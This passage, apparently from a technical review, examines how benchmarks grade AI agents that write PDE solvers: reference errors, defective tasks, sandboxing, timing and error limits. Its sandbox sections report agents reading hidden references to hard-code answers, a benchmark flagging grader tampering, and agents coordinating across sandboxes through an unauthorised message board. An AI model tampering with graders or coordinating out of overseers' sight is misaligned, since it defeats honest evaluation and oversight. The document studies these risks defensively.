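Refining the grid catches some mistakes. Linghu and Wang built numerical references for L-shaped plates on a 121 by 121 grid and found that the values were 3.5% to 4.1% too small. Their program had applied the edge values one grid point inside the boundary at the inward corner, so it solved for a slightly smaller plate. Such an error roughly halves when the grid spacing halves, so a second run on a grid twice as fine would have changed the answer by about 2%.

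They rebuilt the references and compared them with two other calculations, one extrapolated from finite differences and one using finite elements. All three agreed to within 0.15%. Rescoring 224 runs against the new values changed no verdicts, because the error limit for L-shaped plates was 10%. With a 1% limit, accurate programs would have failed against the old references.

### How reference error blurs a verdict

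The triangle inequality gives the size of the effect. Let s be the submission, r the reference and u the true solution. The distance from s to u can't be more than the distance from s to r plus the distance from r to u, and it can't be less than their difference:

‖s − r‖ − ‖r − u‖ ≤ ‖s − u‖ ≤ ‖s − r‖ + ‖r − u‖

Dividing by ‖r‖ turns the first term on each side into the relative error e that the evaluator measures, and the second into the relative error δ of the reference. The submission's true error therefore lies between e − δ and e + δ. If the limit is τ, the submission is certainly accurate enough when e is at most τ − δ and certainly not when e is above τ + δ. When e falls between those values, the true error could be on either side of the limit.

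In *PDEAgent-Bench* the error limit is normally ten times the baseline's error. The median baseline error for tasks with numerical references is 0.00027, which gives a limit of 0.0027. If δ is 0.00003, the uncertain band runs from 0.00267 to 0.00273, about 1% either side of the limit, so few submissions should land in it.

The band matters more when the limit is tight or the reference is poor. The convection–diffusion program described earlier failed by only 0.00009, but its reference was exact, so the failure is not in doubt. With a numerical reference that was off by 0.0001, the same measurement would have been inconclusive. At the benchmark's tightest limit, one part in a million, a typical numerical reference would be useless because its error would be thirty times the limit.

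### References that share a submission's errors

The triangle inequality allows for errors in any direction. When the submission and the reference come from the same method, their errors usually point the same way and partly cancel in the comparison, so the submission looks more accurate than it is.

The effect is easy to calculate for Poisson's equation on a square with the solution sin(πx) sin(πy). The standard finite difference method returns values that are too large by a fraction of about π²h²/12, where h is the grid spacing. Suppose the evaluator uses this method on a 121 by 121 grid to compute the reference solution.

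| Submission | True error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, 121 by 121 grid | 0.000057 | 0 |
| Same method, 61 by 61 grid | 0.00023 | 0.00017 |
| A different method, too small by 0.00023 | 0.00023 | 0.00029 |
| The exact solution | 0 | 0.000057 |

The evaluator would give a perfect score to a program that repeated the reference's error, and a worse score to one that returned the exact solution. The second and third programs are equally accurate, but with a limit of 0.0002, one would pass and the other would fail.

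Linghu and Wang observed the case in the first row. On 32 tasks without a formula, 24 of 128 passing programs matched the reference to within one part in ten billion. Those programs had set up finite difference equations equivalent to the ones behind the reference, so they reproduced its discretisation error along with its values. The experiment's limits of 3% to 10% were far too loose for this to affect a verdict. Tight limits would reward agents for choosing the evaluator's method, although graders compare outputs partly so that agents can choose their own.

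The same cancellation hides outright mistakes. If the reference program and a submission both replace a circle with the same coarse polygon, their temperatures will agree closely even though both were computed for the wrong shape. An evaluator can reduce this risk by computing the reference with a different, more accurate method than the one it expects agents to use.

### Published figures that conflict

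The estimates above rely on the summary tables in *PDEAgent-Bench*, and some of those figures can't all be right.

The gap between the baseline and the reference can be no larger than the sum of g01 and g12, apart from a correction of under 1% for their slightly different denominators. The largest published values are 0.019 for g01 and 0.0086 for g12, so the baseline gap can be at most about 0.028, but its published maximum is 0.049.

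The figures also conflict in the other direction. Since g12 is never more than 0.45 times g01, the baseline gap must be at least about 0.54 times g01. The 95th percentile of g01 is 0.0072, so the 95th percentile of the baseline gap should be at least 0.0039, but the published figure is 0.00034.

The reported baseline errors for the manufactured tasks also conflict. One table lists 0.0047 as the largest error across all 536 manufactured tasks, but another lists a largest error of 0.028 for the 43 tasks on the Burgers equation (a simple model of steepening waves), all of which are manufactured.

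The designers write that all 155 tasks at the tightest limit have manufactured references. But the smallest baseline gap they report for a task with a numerical reference is 5.9 × 10⁻¹¹, which would put that task at the tightest limit too.

Different tables may describe different versions of the dataset, or the refinement figures may cover only some of the 109 tasks. The evaluator uses the limit stored with each task, so the discrepancy doesn't show that any verdict was wrong, but it does leave the loosest limits uncertain. If the largest baseline error is 0.0047, no manufactured task tolerates an error above 4.7%, but if it is 0.028, at least one tolerates 28%. The estimate of 0.00003 for a typical reference is uncertain for the same reason. The task records are public, so anyone can recalculate the tables from them.

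### Correct references for the wrong task

A manufactured formula always solves some problem exactly, but the task may state a different one. This happened in ten of the 290 tasks in the main PDEViBench experiment, all of them Helmholtz tasks with the sign error mentioned earlier. In the case that Linghu and Wang describe in full, the domain is a ring with inner radius a and outer radius b, and the hidden solution is

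u = sin(π(r − a)/(b − a)) cos(2θ)

The task was to solve −Δu − k²u = f, but the formula given for f was Δu + k²u, which has the wrong sign. Because the equation is linear and the intended solution u is zero on both boundary circles, changing the sign of f changes only the sign of the solution. The two programs that solved the equation as stated therefore returned −u, with relative errors of 2.0003 and 2.0001.

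Linghu and Wang found the defect while testing something else. They gave agents the exact solution in some runs and withheld it in others, but required a numerical solution in all of them. On this task, the runs without the exact solution failed, while those with it passed because the agents had written programs for the equation that the supplied solution satisfies. After Linghu and Wang corrected the sign, all four repeat runs passed. They then compared the source terms with the stored solutions for every task in the main experiment. In the ring task, only the formula shown to the agent was wrong, so checking the structured record alone would have missed the error.

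The other 20 defective tasks were the masked ones, two problems repeated ten times each, whose references covered the wrong domains. One domain was an L-shape whose inward corner should have been at 0.5 but was at 8/15. A grid with a spacing of 1/15 has no line at 0.5, so the program that built the domain had probably moved the corner to a neighbouring line. The other was a square with a round hole, and the program had replaced the hole's curved edge with a staircase of grid cells.

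These defects substantially lowered the benchmark's overall pass rate. Agents passed 1,162 of 1,450 runs, or 80.1%. Of the 288 failures, 48 came from the ten sign-error tasks and 100 from the masked tasks, where every run failed, so defective tasks produced more than half of the failures. Without those tasks, the pass rate is 89.2%.

### Checks before release

Most of these defects are cheap to find before any agent sees a task. An evaluator should run at least the following checks:

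1. **Substitute the hidden formula into the printed task.** Software can read the equation and source term from the text the agent will receive, insert the stored solution and calculate both sides at a few hundred random points. They should agree to within rounding. In the square-with-hole task, a reversed source would leave a difference of more than 300 near the hole.
2. **Compare the boundary and initial data with the formula**, again using the printed versions, and confirm that the problem has only one solution.
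3. **Rebuild the domain from its description.** A short separate program can decide which grid points lie inside the stated shape. Any difference from the reference's empty points needs an explanation, and this would have caught all 20 masked tasks.
4. **Test the reference program on a manufactured problem** with the same equation, a similar domain and the same kind of material, including any jumps. The error should fall at the expected rate.
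5. **Refine each numerical reference at least twice and store the estimated remaining error with it.** A sensible rule would be to reject a task if that estimate is more than a tenth of the error limit.
6. **Compute some references a second way.** The second program should use a different method and, if possible, come from a different author. *PDEAgent-Bench* already supports three finite element libraries, so its designers could solve a sample of the 109 tasks in a second one.
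7. **Recalculate every published summary from the final records**, and check that the maxima and percentiles are consistent with each other.
8. **Have several solvers attempt each task from the visible text alone.** If their answers agree with each other but not with the reference, someone should examine the reference and the task statement before blaming the solvers. On the ring task, two different agents failed with the same error of 2.00.

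## Running the solver in isolation and timing it

Once a task and its hidden reference are ready, the evaluator can run the submitted program in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts the files, memory and network connections a program can use. The evaluator also times the run, and the verdict can depend on when the clock starts and stops.

### What the sandbox is for

A sandbox protects the machine that runs the tests, often from accidental errors in the code. For example, a model might write a solver for a 400 by 400 grid that stores its equations as a full table, with a row and a column for each of the 160,000 unknowns. At eight bytes per number, the table needs about 205 GB, more than three times the memory of the server in *PDEAgent-Bench*. Storing only the nonzero entries would take about 10 MB. Without a memory limit, the full table could crash the evaluator and every other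 job on the server.

The sandbox also prevents the solver from reading the reference solutions and scoring code. The public release of *PDEAgent-Bench* includes the pass limits and the scripts that generate the references, so these stay hidden only if the solver has no internet access.

This protection has to begin while the agent is still writing the program. An agent that can open the references at that stage can hard-code their values, and sandboxing only the finished program would not prevent that.

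A sandbox makes results comparable. If every program runs with the same libraries, processor and memory, a difference in runtime is more likely to come from the program itself.

### The environment in PDEAgent-Bench

The designers ran all submissions on one server with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Processor | AMD EPYC 7K62, with 32 cores visible to programs |
| Memory | 62 GB |
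| Longest permitted run | 300 seconds |
| Internet access | Off |
| Files | A separate working directory for each case |
| DOLFINx | Version 0.10.0 |
| Firedrake | Container image tagged "latest", from 2025 |
| deal.II | Container image for version 9.7.1 |

A container packages software with the libraries it depends on, so that it behaves nearly the same on different machines. The designers describe their library versions as pinned, meaning fixed in advance. Finite element libraries sometimes rename commands between releases, so a program written for one version may crash under the next.

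The deal.II image has a version number, but the Firedrake image is tagged "latest", which points to a newer image whenever the developers publish one. Someone who repeats the experiment a year later could test the same programs against different software. The designers could specify the exact image by recording its digest, a code calculated from its contents.

The 300-second limit stops programs that would otherwise run forever. It is separate from each task's own runtime limit, which ranges from 4.8 to 31.2 seconds in the four published examples. A program that exceeds only the task's limit can still earn credit for accuracy before it fails on runtime, but one that exceeds 300 seconds fails at the execution stage and counts as not having run, even if it is accurate. Dong and colleagues allowed 600 seconds instead.

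Anyone who adds another library to the benchmark has to supply a container with fixed versions and set the limits on time, memory and file access. The designers accept the addition only after the baseline solvers produce the expected outputs in that container, which shows that the sandbox lets good programs work. An evaluator should also submit deliberately bad programs, such as one that never stops, one that requests too much memory and one that tries to open a network connection, and confirm that the sandbox stops each of them.

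### Keeping the scorer apart from the program

The most important design choice is which process (a running program with its own memory) runs the submitted code. That process should neither hold the reference solution nor calculate the score.

For Python submissions, the evaluator in *PDEAgent-Bench* imports the submitted file and calls its `solve` function. The submitted code then runs in the process that imported it, and Python does little to stop it from reading or changing other data there. If that process also held the reference, the code could read it even if the prompt left it out. The paper doesn't specify whether the same process does the scoring. The risk is lower for C++ submissions, because the evaluator compiles them into separate programs.

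Running each submission in its own process also helps when submissions are honest. A faulty call to a numerical library can crash the whole process, including any scoring code inside it. PETSc, the equation-solving library that DOLFINx and Firedrake use, keeps one table of options for the whole process, so a tolerance that one submission sets can change how a later one in the same process solves its equations.

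A safer evaluator would work like this:

1. A controller outside the sandbox creates an empty directory and copies in the submitted program and the visible part of the task.
2. It starts a new container with no internet access, fixed limits on memory and processor cores, and no access to the references or scoring code.
3. It starts its own clock, runs the program, and stops the clock when the program finishes or reaches the time limit.
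4. It ends any process that is still running in the container and copies out only the required output files.
5. A separate scoring process, which never loads the submitted code, reads those files as plain numbers and compares them with the reference.

The last step needs care because some file formats can store program objects as well as numbers. NumPy does not load such objects by default, and the scorer should keep that default. It should also reject files that are far too large. The expected files are small, so passing them between processes adds almost no overhead.

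### How often agents interfere with graders

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents try to get around a grader. NVIDIA's benchmark has 235 tasks in which agents speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics processors. When the designers ran their own optimising agents on them, the evaluator flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

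That figure includes programs that broke a task's rules without interfering with the grader, so the rate of tampering was lower. The figure may also be a poor guide to PDE benchmarks. The agents in *SOL-ExecBench* could submit repeatedly, and a shorter measured time always improved their score. In the single-attempt setting of *PDEAgent-Bench*, a model gets no feedback, and a faster solver doesn't score higher once it is within the time limit. An agent may also have less reason to tamper when it can pass a task by returning the exact solution.

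Lin and colleagues run each submission in its own process, so it can't affect later ones. Their evaluator varies the inputs, checks the outputs strictly and confirms that the timing functions haven't changed. A language model reviews the source code for suspicious patterns, and a person examines any program that might become a new baseline. However, the evaluator passes the reference outputs into the process that runs the submission, so the other checks matter more than they would with a fully separate scorer.

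Some of these protections also restrict honest programs. The evaluator bans a legitimate GPU feature to make hidden work easier to detect, and the designers acknowledge that submissions may therefore be unable to match the baseline exactly. A PDE benchmark with a separate scorer avoids this drawback because the scorer doesn't limit which numerical methods an agent can use.

Separate sandboxes can fail to keep agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports this failure among OpenAI agents, which coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

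### When the clock starts and stops

The evaluator should base its verdict on a runtime measured by a clock outside the process, not on the one a submission reports in `meta.json`. Even an honest program may start its timer after loading its libraries or stop it before writing its files, and another program may do neither, so reported runtimes may not cover the same work.

An outside clock measures the whole run, including the time Python takes to start and load the finite element library. DOLFINx and Firedrake also translate each new equation into C code and compile it, then save the result for later runs. Compilation can take several seconds, much longer than a small solve.

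For example, suppose that starting Python and loading the library takes 1.2 seconds. The baseline then solves the problem in 0.1 seconds, and a submission needs 0.5 seconds. The runtime limit is three times the baseline's measured time, as in *PDEAgent-Bench*. The verdict depends on what the clock includes:

| What the evaluator times | Baseline | Limit | Submission | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
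| Only the solve, for both | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | Fail |
| The whole run, for both | 1.3 s | 3.9 s | 1.7 s | Pass |
| The solve for the baseline, the whole run for the submission | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 1.7 s | Fail |
| The whole run for both, plus 3 s of compilation for the submission | 1.3 s | 3.9 s | 4.7 s | Fail |

The submission's solve is five times slower than the baseline's in every row. In the third row even an instantaneous solver would fail, because start-up alone takes longer than the limit. The second row treats both programs equally but is very lenient. If start-up takes s seconds and the baseline's solve takes b, the submission can spend this long on its own solve:

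3(s + b) − s = 2s + 3b

Here that is 2.7 seconds, 27 times as long as the baseline's solve. The runtime test is therefore a poor measure of efficiency when the solve is short.

Start-up time could have affected the result in one published case. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program for the elastic quarter disc with a relative error of 0.000000168, about 35 times smaller than the limit. The program failed because it took 7.53 seconds and the limit was 4.80 seconds. The designers say it used more computation than necessary, but they don't say how much of the time went on start-up, mesh generation or solving.

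The program used quadratic elements, whose error normally falls with the cube of the mesh spacing. A mesh three times coarser would have raised the error about 27-fold, to 0.0000045, still within the limit of 0.0000059. It would also have had about a ninth as many unknowns. If meshing and solving took up most of the 7.53 seconds, the program would probably have passed with the coarser mesh. If loading and compiling took more than 4.80 seconds, it would have failed with any mesh.

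The evaluator has to compile C++ submissions before running them, and the paper doesn't say whether the measured runtime includes this step. On the deal.II track, 35.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts were accurate but too slow, which the designers attribute to solver configuration and efficiency. Counting compilation time would have the same effect, as would using a debug build of deal.II, which makes extra checks and usually runs several times slower than the optimised version.

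What to include in the timing depends on what the measurement is for. Dong and colleagues wanted to compare two numerical methods for carrying a shape around a square, so they timed only the time-stepping loop, on a single core. With one of the methods, refining the grid from 96 to 256 points per side made the loop about 18 times slower, close to the 19 that theory predicts. Judging by their longest run, the coarse calculation took about half a second. Including an extra second of start-up in both timings would have reduced the measured ratio to about seven and hidden how the method scales.

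For a benchmark of complete programs, timing the whole run makes more sense, since that is how long a user would wait. The baseline should then go through the same steps, and most tasks should take much longer to solve than the program takes to start. A generous fixed limit also makes start-up time less important. Linghu and Wang average three runs and allow 30 seconds, so an extra second seldom matters, but a fast solver and a mediocre one can both pass under a limit that loose.

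### Making times comparable

Two runs of the same program rarely take exactly the same time, because the processor's speed varies and other jobs may compete for memory. *PDEAgent-Bench* runs each solver several times and averages the results, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs. A single interruption can skew an average. If a program takes 4.5, 4.6 and 7.0 seconds on the elastic task, its average of 5.4 seconds fails the 4.80-second limit, but its median of 4.6 passes. The median is usually better because interference makes programs slower far more often than it makes them faster.

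The first run needs separate treatment if it includes compilation. If the evaluator keeps compiled code between runs, the average combines one slow run with several fast ones and depends on the number of repeats. If it starts a new container each time, every run includes compilation. Sharing compiled code between submissions is worse, because a later submission could run faster by reusing code compiled for an earlier one. A reasonable solution is to give each submission its own storage for compiled code, run it once untimed, and then time the later runs. The baseline needs to be timed the same way.

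Lin and colleagues take more precautions than would be practical for most PDE benchmarks. For each measurement, they make 10 untimed runs followed by 50 timed ones, and repeat this three times. They also fix the processor's clock speed and run only one job at a time on each GPU. That many runs is practical for kernels that finish in a fraction of a second, but 50 runs of a 30-second solver would take 25 minutes. A PDE evaluator could use three runs for most programs and add more only when the result is close to the limit.

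The evaluator could also save time by checking accuracy first. Accuracy doesn't normally depend on how busy the machine is, so the evaluator can run many submissions at once for this check. It can then time the programs that pass by running them again, one at a time. Timing them side by side would be less fair because solvers of this kind spend much of their time moving data to and from memory, which all the cores share.

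The number of threads, or parallel streams of work within a program, also affects the result. With 32 cores available, some numerical libraries start 32 threads by default and others start one. More threads can speed up a large solve but slow down a small one, where the threads spend longer coordinating than calculating. A container can make this worse if it limits a program to four cores but still reports 32, since the library may then start eight threads per usable core. The evaluator should set the number of threads explicitly and use the same number for the baseline. The published settings for *PDEAgent-Bench* don't include the number of threads for either the solver or the baseline.

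Timing the baseline and the submissions on the same machine is just as important. *PDEAgent-Bench* did this, but the released task records store the resulting limits in seconds, and the replication instructions don't require measuring the baseline again. On a server twice as fast, the elastic program would finish in about 3.8 seconds and pass the stored limit of 4.80 seconds. Rerunning the baseline on that server would lower the limit to 2.4 seconds, and the program would fail again.

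## Setting the error and runtime limits

The stored limits come from the calibration baseline, the separate numerical solution that the designers of *PDEAgent-Bench* computed for each task. If the baseline has a relative L2 error of e_base and takes t_base seconds, a submission passes when its own error and runtime are no greater than

accuracy threshold = max(10 · e_base, 0.000001)

runtime threshold = 3 · t_base

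The same constants apply to every task, library and model. The baseline is well inside both limits on the machine used to time it, so every task has at least one program that can pass it.

### What the constants allow

The factor of 10 lets agents choose their own mesh and method. The designers argue that a factor of 2 or less would fail efficient solvers with slightly coarser meshes, and that a much larger one would accept answers that are qualitatively wrong. The order of convergence gives the amount of coarsening. If a submission uses the baseline's method with a mesh spacing c times larger, its error grows by c^q. Setting c^q = 10 gives

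c = 10^(1/q)

which is about 3.2 for a second-order method and 2.2 for a third-order one. On a flat domain, that means about 10 times fewer unknowns in the first case and 4.6 times fewer in the second.

The designers say the factor can also accommodate a lower-order method, but it leaves less room for that. When a wave sin(kx) is approximated on pieces of length h, standard interpolation estimates put the relative error at about 0.09(kh)² with straight lines and 0.006(kh)³ with quadratics. For a single hump (k = π) on a mesh with 64 cells per side, switching from quadratic to linear elements makes the error about 300 times larger. A program with linear elements would need a much finer mesh than the baseline's, and might then exceed the time limit.

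The factor of 3 on runtime covers differences in implementation, solver settings and library overhead, but allows only a little extra refinement. If runtime is proportional to the number of unknowns in a 2D problem, a program can use a spacing √3, or about 1.7, times finer than the baseline's. In a 3D problem with a direct solver, runtime grows roughly as the square of the number of unknowns, so the spacing can be only 3^(1/6), or about 1.2, times finer. A third-order program that uses the baseline's method therefore has to choose a spacing within a range of about 3.7 to 1 in the first case and 2.6 to 1 in the second. Start-up time widens this range, but the agent has to find it without knowing the baseline's mesh.

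The floor of 0.000001 exists because some baselines are almost perfect. The smallest baseline error is 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, close to rounding error, and a limit of ten times that would fail nearly every sound program. The floor sets the limit for 155 of the 645 tasks. The floor is still strict, since by the estimates above, a program solving for a single hump needs about 57 cells per side to reach it with quadratic elements and about 940 with linear ones.

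| Accuracy threshold | Value |
|---|---|
| Tightest (155 tasks) | 0.000001 |
| Median | 0.0023 |
| 95th percentile | 0.0048 |
| Loosest | 0.49 |

The loosest limit is 49%, ten times the 4.9% difference between one task's baseline and its numerical reference. A submission whose values were all 48% too small would pass. The designers say such tasks are rare and keep them because they are hard, but they suggest that a later version might cap the limit. A cap would be sensible because a field of zeros always has a relative error of 100%, so it would pass any task whose baseline error reached 10%. The designers' 5% filter on numerical references keeps tasks with those references below that point.

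The limits also depend on how carefully someone tuned the baseline. Suppose the designers had solved the same equation with a third-order baseline on a mesh twice as fine. Its error would have been eight times smaller and its runtime perhaps four times longer, so the accuracy limit would have been eight times tighter and the runtime limit four times looser.

### Four graded programs

*PDEAgent-Bench* works through four cases, labelled A to D, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had a single attempt. All four programs used quadratic elements.

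| Case | Baseline error | Error limit | Program's error | Baseline time | Time limit | Program's time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: disc | 1.16 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ (floor) | 6.50 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.05 s | 21.1 s | 2.16 s | Pass |
| B: convection–diffusion | 9.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.02 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.92 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.4 s | 31.2 s | 2.08 s | Too inaccurate |
| C: elastic quarter disc | 5.93 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.68 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.60 s | 4.80 s | 7.53 s | Too slow |
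| D: square with hole | 3.60 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ (floor) | 1.30 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.37 s | 28.1 s | 1.30 s | Too inaccurate |

The disc program's error was about 150 times below the limit, so the program would still have passed with triangles five times larger. It would also have passed without the floor, with a limit of 1.16 × 10⁻⁸.

The program for the square with a hole exceeded its error limit by 30% but used less than a twentieth of its allowed time. With third-order convergence, the mesh needed to be finer by a factor of 1.3^(1/3), or about 1.09, with triangle sides of 0.0137 instead of 0.015. The finer mesh would have raised the runtime to about 1.7 seconds at most.

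The elastic program was well within the error limit but had to cut its runtime by 36%. If runtime is proportional to the number of triangles, lengthening their sides from 0.01 to 0.0125 would have been enough. The error would have roughly doubled to 0.00000033, still 18 times below the limit.

Both programs would probably have passed if they had swapped mesh sizes. With sides of 0.015, the elastic program would have had an error of about 0.00000057 and a runtime of about 3.3 seconds. With sides of 0.01, the program for the square with a hole would have had an error of about 0.0000004 and a runtime of 3 to 4.5 seconds.

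The convection–diffusion program's error exceeded its limit by 10%, but the mesh was probably not the main cause. The interpolation estimate for quadratic elements predicts an error of about 0.00000019 for the elastic program and 0.0000006 for the square with a hole, both within about a factor of two of the measured values. For the convection–diffusion program it predicts about 0.000006, and the measured error was more than 170 times larger. If the mesh had been the main cause, increasing it from 64 to 68 cells per side would have been enough to meet the limit with second-order convergence, and 71 would have been enough even with first-order convergence.

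Something else in the program must have caused most of that error. The program solved its equations with GMRES, an iterative method that may have stopped too early. If so, the remedy was a tighter stopping tolerance, and a finer mesh might not have helped. The program also added a stabilisation term, which suppresses false oscillations when the current is strong but can distort the answer if the formula is incomplete. The task's contradictory boundary instructions are another possible cause.

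### Hidden and disclosed limits

Gemini had no way to determine that one program needed a finer mesh and another a coarser one. In the three-attempt setting, feedback on a program's error or runtime indicates whether to refine or coarsen the mesh, but not by how much.

Dong and colleagues disclosed both limits and had their agent simplify the solve or adjust tolerances when a run was too slow. In one published run, on a problem with a strong current, the program's error was 5.85 × 10⁻⁷, about 930 times smaller than the limit of 5.44 × 10⁻⁴, and it took 1.05 seconds against a limit of 3.48. The agent had no reason to use less computation, because a program that did so would have earned the same pass.

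The researchers reran the agent without this tuning on 107 tasks from four equation families. The pass rate fell from 48.6% to 37.4%, while the share of programs that ran successfully barely changed, from 57.9% to 57.0%. Tuning therefore mostly helped programs that already ran successfully.

However, the prompts in that study include the exact solution for manufactured tasks, so the agent can measure its error directly. An agent without the exact solution can run two meshes, one twice as fine, and apply the estimate described earlier for numerical references. If a third-order method gives answers that differ by 0.0007, the answer from the finer mesh has an error of about 0.0007 / 7, or 0.0001. A benchmark can therefore state its accuracy limit without giving the agent the solution.

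Disclosing the limit would also reveal little about the baseline. In *PDEAgent-Bench*, an agent given a limit of 0.000902 could infer that the baseline's error was 0.0000902, but it couldn't work out the mesh or the method from that number.

### How much the multipliers matter

The designers tested whether their choice of constants affected how the models compared. They first set the accuracy multiplier to 2, 5, 10, 50 and 100, keeping the runtime multiplier at 3. Pass rates rose gradually, and the top three systems stayed in the same order: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They then set the runtime multiplier to 1, 2, 3 and 5, keeping the accuracy multiplier at 10. No model's pass rate changed by more than 4 percentage points, and Gemini stayed ahead of the other two, which were nearly level.

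Individual verdicts are less stable, since all three published failures would pass with multipliers within the tested range. The convection–diffusion program and the one for the square with a hole would pass with an accuracy multiplier of 50, and the elastic program would pass with a runtime multiplier of 5. The designers chose these cases to illustrate different outcomes, so they are not a representative sample.

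The small effect of the runtime multiplier suggests that most accurate programs were faster than the baseline. Three of the four published programs took less than a third of the baseline's time. But the designers ran the sensitivity tests only on the DOLFINx tasks, so we don't know how much a different multiplier would have changed the results for deal.II, where runtime failures were far more common.

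The tests also kept the baselines fixed. Baselines tuned by someone else would move the limits by different amounts on different tasks, which could affect the ranking in ways that a single multiplier can't show.

### What one number for the whole grid misses

Even a well-chosen limit applies only to what the evaluator measures. The relative L2 error can hide a large mistake at one point, and the median limit of 0.0023 is loose enough to let one through. On a 100 by 100 grid of values close to 1, a 20% error at a single point gives a relative L2 error of 0.2 / √10,000, or 0.002. In general, an error of d at m out of N such points gives d√(m/N), so a 4.6% error over a 5 by 5 patch would just reach the limit.

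The single-point error would be 20% under the maximum norm, which divides the largest difference by the largest reference value. This norm works well for smooth fields but badly for sharp fronts. If a field jumps from 0 to 1 halfway across the grid and a solver puts the jump one column too far along, the maximum error is 100%, even though the front is off by 1% of the width. The relative L2 error is about 14%. The relative L1 error, which adds up absolute differences instead of squares, is 2%.

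Dong and colleagues used the L1 version for a slotted disk carried once around a square. On a 96 by 96 grid, a simple first-order method had an error of 1.19, worse than the 1.00 for a field of zeros. A fifth-order method designed for sharp fronts had an error of 0.46 on the same grid. Even if the fifth-order run were the baseline, a limit of ten times its error would accept any plausible output, including a field of zeros. For problems like this, a designer should set the limit directly or grade the position of the front.

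A solver can also have a low L2 error while missing the variation it is supposed to calculate. Suppose the correct temperatures rise steadily from 399 to 401 kelvin across a plate. A program that returned 400 everywhere would have a relative error of 0.0014 and pass the median limit. The coefficient of determination, R², detects this failure because it compares the squared error with the variation of the reference around its average. R² is 0 for the constant answer and 1 for a perfect one.

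*PDEAgent-Bench* records R² only for diagnosis. On the deal.II tasks, passing programs had an average R² of 0.75 for GPT-5.4 and 0.74 for the CodePDE agent. These low averages could come from nearly constant fields, where R² is unreliable, or from loose error limits. The designers would have to check each task to find out which, because the published averages don't show it.

A feature that falls between the grid points is invisible to every one of these measures. Consider a substance that a current carries from left to right while a steady source adds more:

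−εu″ + u′ = 1, with u = 0 at both ends

For small ε the solution is very nearly

u = x − e^((x−1)/ε)

The solution climbs steadily almost to 1, then drops to zero in a layer about ε wide at the right-hand wall. Suppose ε is 0.0001 but a program uses 0.001 by mistake. With 100 evenly spaced points, the last one before the wall is 0.0101 away from it, and the program's value there is wrong by only 0.00004. The relative L2 error is about 0.000007, so the program passes easily, even though its slope at the wall is about −1,000 instead of about −10,000.

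Some benchmark tasks could have layers this thin. An illustrative record in *PDEAgent-Bench* sets ε to 0.001 and the current to (100, 100) on a 50 by 50 grid. Any layer at the wall would be about 0.000007 wide, nearly 3,000 times thinner than the grid spacing. The evaluator could put extra grid points near the wall, or require the program to report the slope there separately. The program should calculate the slope from its own mesh, because the evaluator can't recover it from widely spaced values.

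A conservation check tests whether the outflow equals the amount the source adds. It would not catch the wrong ε, because the faulty program balances the two correctly for its own value of ε. Such checks are better at finding leaks. A solver that loses 0.1% of the dye in a closed tank during a short test could pass the median limit, but it would lose about 10% in a run 100 times as long. The evaluator can detect this loss without a reference solution by comparing the total amount of dye at the start and end.

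### Fixed limits

A benchmark can avoid baselines by using the same limits for a whole group of tasks. Linghu and Wang require an error of at most 0.01 and a runtime of at most 30 seconds for all their manufactured tasks. For the tasks without a formula, they allow 24 seconds and an error of at most 0.03, 0.04 or 0.10, depending on the equation family. Fixed limits are easy to explain, and nobody has to tune or time a baseline.

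A single error limit has the drawback that it can be very loose for some problems and tight for others. On tasks about heat flow through uneven materials, the median error of OpenAI's Codex agent was about 1/600 of the limit. On tasks that combined flow, diffusion and a chemical reaction, it was about 1/9 of the limit.

That second family also shows that whether a program passes a fixed limit can depend on the output grid. In a later experiment, agents wrote 16 programs that estimated slopes from the upstream side, a first-order method, and solved directly on the output grid. On a 16 by 16 grid, their errors were between 0.057 and 0.079, so all 16 failed the limit of 0.04. On a 31 by 31 grid, the same programs had errors between 0.025 and 0.035, and all passed. In the main experiment on these tasks, agents had received a coding guide with instructions to compute on a mesh four times finer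 than the output grid, and every program passed. The failures were fair because the answers were too inaccurate, but they were due in large part to the choice of a 16 by 16 output grid.

Pass counts under a generous limit can also hide large differences between programs. Linghu and Wang gave agents 128 tasks twice, once with a guide that prescribed the numerical method and once with a guide that left the choice open. The agents passed 80 tasks with the first guide and 77 with the second. But when they chose their own methods, the errors were on average about 15 times smaller, and the programs ran 9.3 seconds longer.

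### Scoring error and cost

A benchmark can preserve such differences by reporting the error itself. Li and colleagues set no pass limit in CodePDE. They average the relative error over 100 instances of each equation, then combine the five averages with a geometric mean, the fifth root of their product. They report runtime and a grid-refinement test separately. This score distinguishes an error of 0.0001 from one of 0.0004, though both would pass a limit of 0.01.

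The geometric mean treats equal ratios equally, so cutting an error from 0.0001 to 0.00001 improves the overall score as much as cutting one from 1 to 0.1, although only the second change turns a useless answer into a rough one. Before refinement, GPT-4o's errors on the five equations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.77, and its overall score was 0.017. Someone who saw only the overall score might think the model was accurate to about 2%, even though its solver for one equation was useless.

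The published scores also depend on choosing the best of several programs, up to 32 before refinement, by comparing them with the reference. Someone with a new problem has no reference. Li and colleagues suggest the refinement test as another way to select a solver, which doesn't require knowing the answer.

Neither a pass limit nor an error score rewards an agent for finding a cheap solution. Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SimulCost*, do this for a narrower task, in which a model sets one parameter of an existing simulator, such as its mesh resolution or time step. An attempt succeeds if the result is close enough to a reference, with separate limits for low, medium and high accuracy. Its efficiency is

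E = (reference cost / model's cost) × S

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. When the model gets a single guess, the reference cost is that of the cheapest adequate setting found by a systematic search. When it gets up to ten trials, the reference is the cost of the search.

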